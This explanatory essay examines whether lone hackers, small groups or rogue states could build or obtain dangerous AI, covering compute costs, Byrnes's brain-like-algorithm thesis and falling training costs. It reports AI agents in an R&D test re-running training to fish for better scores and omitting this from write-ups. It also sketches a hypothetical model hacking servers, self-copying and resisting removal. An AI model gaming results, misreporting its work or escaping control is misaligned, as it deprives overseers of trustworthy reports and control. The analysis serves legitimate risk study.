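# Lone Hackers and Rogue States as Sources of AI Risk

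## Who the actors are and what it would take to rule them out

Most writing about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the few companies that build the most capable systems. Lone hackers and rogue states raise a different worry, that an individual, a small group or an isolated government could build or obtain an AI system and, on purpose or by mistake, cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Many people who take this seriously hold only that nobody can rule it out, which is a much weaker claim than that it is likely and calls for different evidence.

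### History of the idea

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine smart enough to improve itself would keep finding improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a small team to start this process. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints a 2011 exchange in which he described this with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In his scenario, a programming team much like others of the day adds a few deep insights to the published ones, works in private for a while and produces a program able to rewrite itself. Robin Hanson, an economist, replied that small groups do not innovate that way, because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team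 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and planned to use better tools to build better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later and displaced no competitors. Even so, Hanson called the basement scenario a small chance worth protecting against.

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write, reason and code. When they arrived, the best of them took so much computing power that attention moved to the few companies able to pay for it. Steven Byrnes defends a version of the basement scenario in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), but writes that most safety researchers place the old story somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". Researchers still discussed small actors, but more often as recipients of the technology than as its inventors. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*,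 Yudkowsky allowed that some leaders of the top laboratories would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and said he was pessimistic about what happens once the technology has spread beyond them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise warn that the spread of AI systems with the skills of hackers and virologists would lower the barriers for "rogue actors".

### Three kinds of actor

The term "rogue actor" is too broad to be useful because it covers both a teenager and a government, which face different obstacles. Actors are better grouped by their resources than by their intentions.

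A small actor is an individual or small group with no state backing and a budget far below that of a leading AI company. The category is wide, with organisations such as Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo at its upper end. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes both as well-resourced and as having sought nuclear and biological weapons. A start-up is a borderline case, and its classification depends much more on budget than on headcount. A company of thirty people is a small actor if it has a few million dollars, but not if it has several billion, since it can then rent the hardware that the leading companies use.

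"Rogue state" is a contested political label for a government that is isolated or sanctioned and defies international rules. It has no agreed legal meaning, and governments tend to apply it to their adversaries. For AI risk, the relevant feature is that such a state has revenue, spies and territory but lacks free access to the world market in advanced chips. Criminal groups that a state shelters are a borderline case. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), in *Converging Risks* (2026), notes that state-backed proxies, private contractors and volunteer networks have long been familiar in cyber operations and let governments deny involvement. If the government merely tolerates the group, the group has a small actor's budget but doesn't have to fear the local police. If the government supplies money or machines, the group has a state's means and should be classed with the state.

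A major developer is a company or state programme able to train the most capable models of its time. This includes a secret programme run by a great power, however lawless, because it has the resources. Such a programme is also a covert project, meaning one that its sponsors hide from inspectors, intelligence services or treaty partners. Small actors and rogue states can run covert projects too.

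### Compute, weights and the ways to get a model

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. The rest is a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the right one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of fragments of text.

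Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Engineers use a rule of thumb for language models: six operations per weight for every fragment of training text. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion fragments of text therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 500 years to do this computation, and five thousand such chips would take about five weeks.

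Running the finished model takes far less computation than training it. Each fragment of output takes about two operations per weight, and 70 billion weights fit in the memory of a few such chips. So anyone with the weights and modest hardware can run, copy and alter the model, for example by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Some companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them monitor customers and cut them off. Others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and can't monitor or cut off the people who do.

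An actor could get a dangerous system in three ways. The first is to invent a new method, which requires an idea that nobody has had yet. If Byrnes is right that such a method might train on something like one gaming graphics card, chips and money would hardly matter. The second is to train a model with known methods, where the obstacle is the amount of computation described above and its cost. The third is to download, copy or steal a model that someone else has trained. The forum post *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* adds a less conspicuous variant, in which the actor takes a job at the organisation that has the secrets and behaves well until there is a chance to take them.

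Evidence against one of these routes often doesn't make the others less likely. The cost of training a frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time) is a very good reason to doubt that a lone hacker will train one, but not to doubt that the hacker will download one.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person intends and carries out with an AI system's help. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that its operators cannot stop from pursuing goals they did not intend. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, described both to a US Senate subcommittee. It said a future system might act as a "malicious mentor" that walks non-experts through making dangerous weapons, or might "break out of the box" and operate across computer networks as an independent actor.

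Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a short scenario in which a hacker collective backed by a rogue state releases a highly adaptive computer virus against an enemy's financial system, in retaliation for an earlier attack. The virus spreads to AI systems throughout banking, commerce, health care and defence and makes them behave destructively and incoherently. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services, and the economy collapses.

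As an example of loss of control, suppose a four-person company downloads a capable model and removes its restrictions because they get in the way. The company sets it to earn money online with as little supervision as possible. More computing power brings in more money, so the system breaks into other people's servers and copies itself onto them. When the founders notice, they switch off their own machines, but the copies keep gathering resources and resisting removal.

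Nobody in that company wished anyone harm, so a threat assessment limited to terrorists would miss them. Early writers mainly had this sort of case in mind. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, explained that his institute worried less about "bad" actors building self-improving AI than about nobody knowing how to build it with known, stable preferences. If that is still true when small groups get the technology, their good intentions will not protect anybody.

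Neither story would necessarily end in catastrophe. Bostrom defines civilisational devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Martin's virus might well fall short of that. The four founders' runaway system might be only an expensive nuisance if defenders can remove it from the servers.

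### Three senses of "ruled out"

An outcome can be ruled out if it is physically impossible, if it is too improbable to matter, or if somebody can reliably prevent it. Nuclear history has examples of all three.

Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so physics rules out making one from ordinary materials. No known physical law sets a comparable minimum for dangerous AI, and the human brain shows that something small can be highly intelligent while using little power.

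The calculations behind a judgment that something is improbable can be wrong. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954, American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. With AI there is much less to calculate from. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction through AI is too unlike past events for anyone to infer its odds from them, and that we also lack the theory needed to deduce those odds. The essay is criticizing alarming estimates, but its argument also undercuts reassuring ones.

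Whether a probability is small enough to ignore also depends on the stakes. A one in 100,000 chance each year that a billion people die amounts to an average of 10,000 deaths a year, and governments regulate many things that kill fewer people.

People who say that terrorists cannot get the bomb usually have prevention in mind. As far as anyone knows, no group outside government has ever had one, because the material is hard to make and has been controlled for decades, but that could change. Equivalent prevention for AI would require policing good enough to make it virtually impossible for any individual or small group to do what is forbidden. Bostrom points out that no state can do this at present, even for acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.

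The claim that nobody can rule out a catastrophe from a small actor is interesting if it means that nobody can show the chance is negligible and that no existing safeguard reliably removes it. If "rule out" means "show to be physically impossible", the claim is nearly trivial.

### The argument in five premises

The case can be set out as a chain:

1. Some level of AI capability lets one actor cause a catastrophe.
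2. That level is, or will come, within reach of a small actor or rogue state.
3. At least one actor within reach would be malicious or careless.
4. Nobody would find and stop that actor in time.
5. Defences would not contain the damage.

All five conditions have to hold for the same system and the same actor. A model that anyone can download today is within reach of these actors, and a vastly superhuman AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but these are different systems, so the two points together don't show that such an actor could cause one.

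The more destructive a technology is, the fewer actors it takes to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom compares two inventions, each of which a semi-skilled team of five could complete in a year. Most cities would probably survive if the product were one bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb. If it were a germ that kills billions from a single release, one success would be enough, and he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years unless governments gained far stronger means of prevention. He calls the people who would do such a thing even at great harm to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He regards it as an open question whether some future technology will put the world in this position, and thinks it unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that none will.

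A critic can rule out the outcome by showing that any one of the five premises is false. If nobody can do that, the outcome has not been ruled out, even if nobody has shown that any of the premises is true.

Showing that the outcome is likely takes much more, because the probabilities of the premises multiply. Five premises at 50 per cent each give about 3 per cent, and five at 80 per cent give about 33 per cent. Five equally probable premises must each reach about 87 per cent before the outcome is more likely than not. Each figure must be the probability of that premise given that the earlier ones are true. FAS, which breaks risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence, warns against treating such factors as independent, because attackers adapt to defences.

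Multiplying probabilities can also help the critic, since five premises at 6 per cent each bring the total below one in a million even if none of them is false. But the critic then needs to justify the 6 per cent, and neither side has much evidence for its numbers. Assuming that AI improves very suddenly, *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* gives each of three conditions a probability of 0.5: that a malicious actor exists, that one gets the code for a human-level AI, and that one then uses it to take over the world. The result is one in eight. A commenter multiplied four guesses of his own about a single plan, befriending a technology billionaire and betraying him years later, and got one in 20 million. The first estimate covers anybody in the world and the second covers only one man's scheme, but both are built mostly on guesses. A reader can't tell from a probability of 0.5 alone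 whether it is based on data or means "no idea".

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) distinguishes how strongly the evidence supports a possibility from how far it leaves that possibility open. Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those faces alone, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But your Belief in a star, in the technical sense, is only 1/6, because you have seen a star on just one of the six faces. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because every face except the two blank ones could have a star. The gap between the two numbers is ignorance, and it disappears once you have seen all six faces.

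Calling an outcome "likely" is well supported only if its Belief is high, while calling it "hard to rule out" requires only high Plausibility. Lohn shows how much the two can differ with an estimate of 0.25 for extinction through AI by 2100. An expert who is 25 per cent certain of catastrophe and 75 per cent certain of safety can give that figure, and the Plausibility of catastrophe is then 0.25. An expert who is 0.1 per cent certain of catastrophe, 0.3 per cent certain of safety and ignorant about the rest can give the same figure, but the Plausibility is then 0.997.

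The same method works on the five premises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence for each premise gives a Belief of 0.3, the evidence against it comes to 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 is ignorance, so its Plausibility is 0.9. If the evidence on each premise is independent of the rest, Beliefs multiply and so do Plausibilities. The Belief that the whole chain holds is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.002, and its Plausibility is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With these numbers, it would be correct to call the catastrophe both unproven and impossible to dismiss. If research cut the Plausibility of any one premise to 0.01, the Plausibility of the whole chain could not exceed 0.01, however strong the evidence for the other four.

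## Could a small team invent an AI that needs little computing power?

A training method that needed few chips and little money would remove the main obstacle for small actors. Byrnes, who studies how machines might learn the way brains do, thinks such a method exists and somebody will eventually find it. He estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop continuously into superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in almost every field.

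### The argument from the brain

Byrnes starts from the fact that all humans have roughly the same brain. People invented farming, science, computers and rockets without any redesign of that brain, though none of these had any obvious use on the African savannah. The instructions for growing it fit into the human genome, about 750 megabytes, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. He infers that the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple. He places most of it in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as 100 million repeating units that start out random and learn from experience. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what these units do. He argues that none can be both correct and complete, because a programmer could already have turned such a theory into a working mind.

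In his view, language models lack this algorithm. They get most of their ability from imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would start from nothing and work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more.

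Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming card could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his estimate is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. He expects the method to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence with between 0 and 30 person-years of research, in two years at most. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, describes millions of person-years of work over the same gap. If he is right, tens of thousands of actors around the world could then build such a system. Developers might reach superintelligence while still testing, before they have a product on sale.

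The 30 person-years cover only the work done after the method first does something impressive that language models can't do. Byrnes says that most of the work comes before then. People have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out the brain's algorithm, without success. So he is predicting that little work will remain after a search of unknown length. In 2025, he guessed that the new method would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

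The idea goes back to what Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 blog debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky also saw the short evolutionary step from chimpanzee to human as a sign that a few changes in a mind's design can make an enormous difference. Byrnes mostly agrees with Yudkowsky, but his argument doesn't depend on a program that rewrites itself. He argues that by the time an AI is good enough at AI research to do that, it is good at everything else too, and the critical step has already happened.

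The history of language models looks more like Hanson's picture, with thousands of researchers contributing improvements over many years. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replied that this long tail of improvements is partly a misreading, and that the rest arises because language models depend on huge amounts of data and computation, which a brain-like system would not. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote the most detailed reply to the essay, still considers the history evidence against Byrnes. Anyone who expected slow, continuous progress could have predicted massive investment in AI before superintelligence, while the basement story gave no reason to expect it. Greenblatt treats this as evidence of about two to one against the basement story. That would lower someone's confidence in the story from 90 per cent to 82 per cent, so it shouldn't settle the matter for anyone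 who was already confident.

### Why nobody has found it

One objection is that a far better method would make so much money that someone would have found it by now. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, and concedes that people rarely overlook breakthroughs of great commercial value. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. They aren't very convincing, because hardly anyone was looking for a better suitcase, while many well-paid people are looking for better AI.

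His stronger example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. When he wrote, nobody had proved it, even though it had carried a million-dollar prize for 25 years. He doubted that billions of dollars of corporate effort would necessarily have produced a proof. He also thought the proof might be short and elegant, as many hard-won proofs are.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that all the steps were valid.

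Byrnes can still use the example. The proof had existed, unfound, for 167 years, so the failure to find it was never good evidence that it didn't exist. But the rest of the story favours his critics. Williams recounts that a language model first resolved a somewhat famous mathematical problem only six months before this proof was found. Once AI companies put serious effort into mathematics, an employee of a major developer quickly solved the most famous problem of all, using that developer's model. The proof also doesn't look elegant so far. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

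The evidence could still shift back towards Byrnes's view. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival 900-page draft without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. They are still working through it. If it holds up, a person reached the result at about the same time without an AI model or a data centre.

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams reports that experienced forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve even one more of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. Anyone who confidently says that nobody will discover a new learning algorithm soon would be making the same kind of judgment with less evidence.

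### Doubts about a simple secret

A short description can be very hard to find. Guessing a twelve-character password, for example, could take centuries. The size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's algorithm can be, but it is weak evidence of how long people will need to discover that algorithm. Greenblatt points out that the core of a modern language model is also simple. A 30-page guide could explain it, but today's models took many years of research to develop.

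Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that the brain can't depend on a single crucial trick. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that help individually. If there are twenty, researchers might find a few, get a mediocre AI, and then need years to find the others. A third commenter replied with an analogy to the steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may not have a working engine until the last piece is in place.

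Byrnes answers that a half-finished brain-like system would be worse than a language model, so nobody would notice it until it was nearly complete. This is plausible and explains why there might be little warning, but it doesn't show that little work would remain after that point. If the twenty innovations are all hard, several could still be left to make.

Other critics doubt that AI researchers have anything left to learn from the cortex. One cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The critic also notes that researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM roughly match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that the design matters less than the amount of computation. But these systems all learn by predicting text, so they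 may share the limits of that approach. Their similar scores are decent evidence that there isn't a much better way to build a language model, but weak evidence about systems that learn in some other way.

A commenter who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thinks the cortex does roughly what a transformer does and that language models lack the deeper parts. If so, a small team that invented the missing parts would still need a good language model to add them to, and the companies that own the best ones would have a head start.

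### How much computing power a brain-like learner needs

The brain gives a rough way to estimate the computing power. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* puts a human lifetime of learning at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and the cost of that much computation, in 2025, at about $200,000. A good gaming card can sustain about 10¹⁴ operations a second, so one card would need

(3 × 10²³) ÷ 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10⁹ seconds,

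which is about 95 years. To finish in two weeks would take about 2,500 cards.

Jacob Cannell gets higher numbers in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He estimates that the brain performs perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second at its synapses, the connections between its cells, and that learning takes 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, for a total of 10²³ operations. He thinks today's chips would need between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP to match this, because they are poorly suited to the brain's sparse pattern of activity.

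| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one chip at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Chips for a two-week run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, a thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | 6 years | 165 |
| Commenter, one human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | 95 years | 2,500 |
| Cannell, low | 10²⁴ | 320 years | 8,300 |
| Cannell, high | 10²⁶ | 32,000 years | 830,000 |

The top of the range is 5,000 times the bottom. A project at the bottom fits into a few racks of equipment, while one at the top takes more computation than GPT-4 did.

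A small team would need to cut the commenter's 2,500 chips by a factor of 250 to get down to ten. Using data-centre chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second cuts the number by a factor of four, and training for six months instead of two weeks cuts it by another factor of 13. The remaining factor of about five has to come from a more efficient algorithm, or from the commenter's estimate being too high. None of these reductions is outlandish, but training on a single gaming card within a year is much harder, because the whole job would have to be about 95 times smaller than the commenter thinks.

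Byrnes accepts that a researcher with one gaming card might need many months to train such an AI. He expects people to use something like ten H100s, which are powerful data-centre chips, and to finish in a couple of weeks. If one gaming card can run a human-level mind at human speed, as he believes, then fitting twenty years of learning into two weeks means learning about 520 times faster than a human. Ten H100s have roughly 40 times the computing power of the card. The remaining factor of 13 would have to come from wasting less time than a growing human does. That seems possible, since children spend much of their time sleeping and playing, but nobody has tested it.

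Memory is another problem. Cannell puts the brain's memory capacity at perhaps 10 terabytes and a high-end chip's at 100 gigabytes, so matching the brain's capacity would take about a hundred chips. Byrnes's ten chips would be enough only if intelligence doesn't require most of that capacity.

But a start-up or a rich sect could afford a dangerous project too big for a basement. It could rent $200,000 worth of computation, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. The $200,000 covers only one run of the right algorithm, however. If a team needed a hundred full-sized attempts to find that algorithm, the bill would be $20 million. Another commenter questioned using a human lifetime as the yardstick, since evolution needed vastly more experience to design the brain. Human researchers search less blindly than evolution and can try ideas on small models first,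 so the true cost probably lies somewhere in the enormous range between the cost of a single run and that of repeating evolution's search.

### Why a big company might still get there first

A method that eventually becomes cheap may be expensive when it first works. Greenblatt expects early versions of a brain-like system to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain. By the commenter's figures, such a system would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost about $200 million, which only a large company or a state could afford. He thinks somebody will use a big cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. If he is right, larger actors will already have powerful AI by the time small ones can afford to build it.

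He also expects developers to mix the new method with imitation of human text, because that would give useful results sooner and make the jump more gradual. Byrnes doubts that the mixture would help. He argues that if Alice automatically repeated whatever she heard Bob say, she would learn less than if she stopped to ask what Bob meant.

AlphaZero gives mixed support to the idea that a small team could build a powerful AI with little computing power. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best in 25 hours of training, which fits Byrnes's picture of a system that quickly surpasses humans. But Greenblatt calculates that going from a skilled amateur to a strongly superhuman player takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. If the same held for general intelligence, a team that reached human level with ten chips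 would need 300 to 3,000 chips to go as far beyond it in the same time. As Cannell notes, AlphaZero trained on 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any human could in a lifetime.

Greenblatt gives about 3 per cent to the full scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He says he would probably go a little higher out of respect for people who disagree with him. His estimate is an informed guess about a narrow event, and it excludes a small team that takes six months or rents a hundred chips. It also comes from one of the essay's main critics, and 3 per cent is far too high to treat the scenario as ruled out.

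### What the progress of 2026 changes

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that language models would not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", whatever training people added. He expected the question to be settled fairly soon. If he is wrong, a major developer will probably build the first superintelligence before a small team finds an algorithm that needs little computing power.

Some of Byrnes's supporting claims now look wrong. He thought language models would naturally level off at existing human knowledge, but Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which no human had proved. Alpöge steered the search but credits the model with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Byrnes also expected language models to remain research aids comparable to search engines and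 programming tools. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at Anthropic's research in October 2026 and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

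His main claim is harder to judge. He proposed testing whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. Proving theorems is a poor substitute for this test because a computer can check a proof, and so show exactly when a model in training has succeeded. Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked several models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models earned 65 per cent of the available marks on ordinary office work at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects.

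Of language models' weaknesses, their difficulty learning from experience fits his theory best. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in July in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, to see whether they improve. The results suggested that they struggle to, whereas people get better at board games by playing them. This somewhat supports the view that language models lack something brains have. But he predicted that they would never get it, and one weak result in a year of very fast progress can't establish that.

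Byrnes also argues that even if language models discover the new method themselves, the world afterwards will be just as dangerous. That may be true, but the danger would then be more likely to start with the companies that have the best models, since they would probably make the discovery. Small actors would have to wait for it to leak or for someone to publish it.

### AI assistants as research staff

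A small team might instead use AI to make up for the researchers it can't hire. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this by Epoch AI. The testers chose a recent training technique invented by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the technique, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent something as good. Neither model had internet access, and each had 3,000 hours on a single chip. That equals ten chips for twelve and a half days, which is close to what Byrnes thinks would be enough to train a human-level mind.

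Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for that, the testers put the figure at 15 per cent. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The write-ups may be a bigger concern for a small team than the scores. When the models got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better number. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye conclude that a human would have to check all of the research carefully, but a small team is short of experts who can do that.

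The technique was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding it from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither fully solved the task. So the models had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying it out. But the test covers only one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago would have.

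The labour itself is cheap. In another experiment, described in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* (Buntz, 2026), academic researchers gave two AI agents $3,000 each to pay for running their models, with a separate budget for chips. The agents had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, which works out at $500 a day each. SingularityHub reports that they ran hundreds of experiments but rushed the work. Neither spent half its money, and one stopped with 110 hours left. At $500 a day, a team could run ten agents for a year for about $1.8 million, less than many start-ups raise in their first year. The team would get a lot of competent engineering, but these results suggest it probably wouldn't get a new kind of AI.

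The discovery Byrnes has in mind is also much larger than anything these tests measure. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. The starting point is 3,290 steps, and the latest record claimed by anyone is 2,600, a saving of 21 per cent. Cutting training compute by a factor of a thousand would take about thirty successive savings of that size. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that Claude can now handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, but Byrnes's scenario depends on a paradigm shift.

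If AI assistants become able to make such discoveries, major developers will probably benefit first, because they have stronger models than the ones they sell and far more chips for experiments. They also keep much of what they learn secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A small team would have to rediscover the methods that developers keep secret, unless somebody leaked them.

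## How the cost of reaching a given capability falls

Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper every year, so a training run that only a major developer can afford now may later fit a small budget. An actor with little money and no new ideas could therefore reach that capability by waiting. Researchers disagree about how long the wait would be, and their estimates of the yearly fall in cost range from about twofold to well over tenfold.

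### Cheaper hardware and better algorithms

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two ways that training a model to a given performance becomes cheaper. Chipmakers sell more operations per dollar, and researchers find algorithms that reach the same performance with fewer operations. Performance here means a directly measurable score, such as how accurately a model predicts text.

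If i is the money spent, b the number of operations and p the performance, then b = fₕ(i) and p = fₐ(b), which combine into

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

The two improvements multiply. If a dollar buys twice as many operations and a new algorithm needs only a third as many, the cost falls to a sixth.

Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years, or grew 1.4-fold a year. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed to recognise images at a fixed accuracy every nine months, a 2.5-fold reduction a year. Together, these gains would cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy 3.5-fold a year. Actual prices fit this quite well. Training a program to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. For language models, Pilz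 and colleagues cite GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Hardware is the slower of the two. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expected a $200,000 computation to cost $30,000 five years later. That is a fall of about 1.5-fold a year, which is roughly what better chips alone would bring.

### Why new dangers usually appear at the top first

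Cheaper training lets more actors reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets every actor get more performance from the same budget, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders also benefit, so they stay ahead while everyone else advances.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model with a dangerous ability would cost $300 million today, and that this cost falls threefold each year. A company that spends $100 million per run gets the ability in one year, and a start-up that spends $1 million gets it in 5.2 years. By then, the company's $100 million buys a model that would cost $30 billion to train today.

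The company is therefore likely to encounter the danger first, possibly without warning. Performance rises smoothly with computation, but an ability such as writing working code can appear abruptly, at a level of performance that is hard to predict. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time.

Their basic model assumes everyone has the same methods. A wholly new method that needed few chips could let smaller developers overtake the leaders. The leaders' advantage also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so more spending can add little. But the biggest developers are raising their budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter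 of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the same pattern to distinguish two policy targets. One is the frontier, where a government tries to track or limit the most capable models of the day. These need enormous computing clusters, which are fairly easy to find. The other is a fixed capability that a government wants to keep out of the wrong hands, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Restricting a fixed capability gets harder every year, however expensive it was at first. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand.

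Toner compares this fall in cost to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She proposes preparing defences during the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and reaching small actors. She warns that this period may be too short, for example if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

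### How long a small actor would have to wait

If a capability costs A at first and its cost falls by a factor of k each year, the cost after t years is A ÷ kᵗ. Setting this equal to a target cost B gives

t = ln(A/B) ÷ ln(k).

Suppose a major developer first reaches a capability for $100 million, and a small actor can spend $100,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000 before the small actor can afford it. If the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year (k = 3), this takes ln(1,000) ÷ ln(3), or about 6.3 years. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year (k = 10), it takes 3 years.

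A higher starting price makes little difference. If the first run cost $1 billion, the wait would be 2.1 years longer at k = 3 and one year longer at k = 10. If the price of the leading run also rises fourfold every year, new capabilities still spread, but each year's take longer to do so than the previous year's, by 1.3 years at k = 3 and 0.6 years at k = 10.

The $100,000 covers only one successful run, not failed attempts, salaries or data, so the formula gives something like an earliest date.

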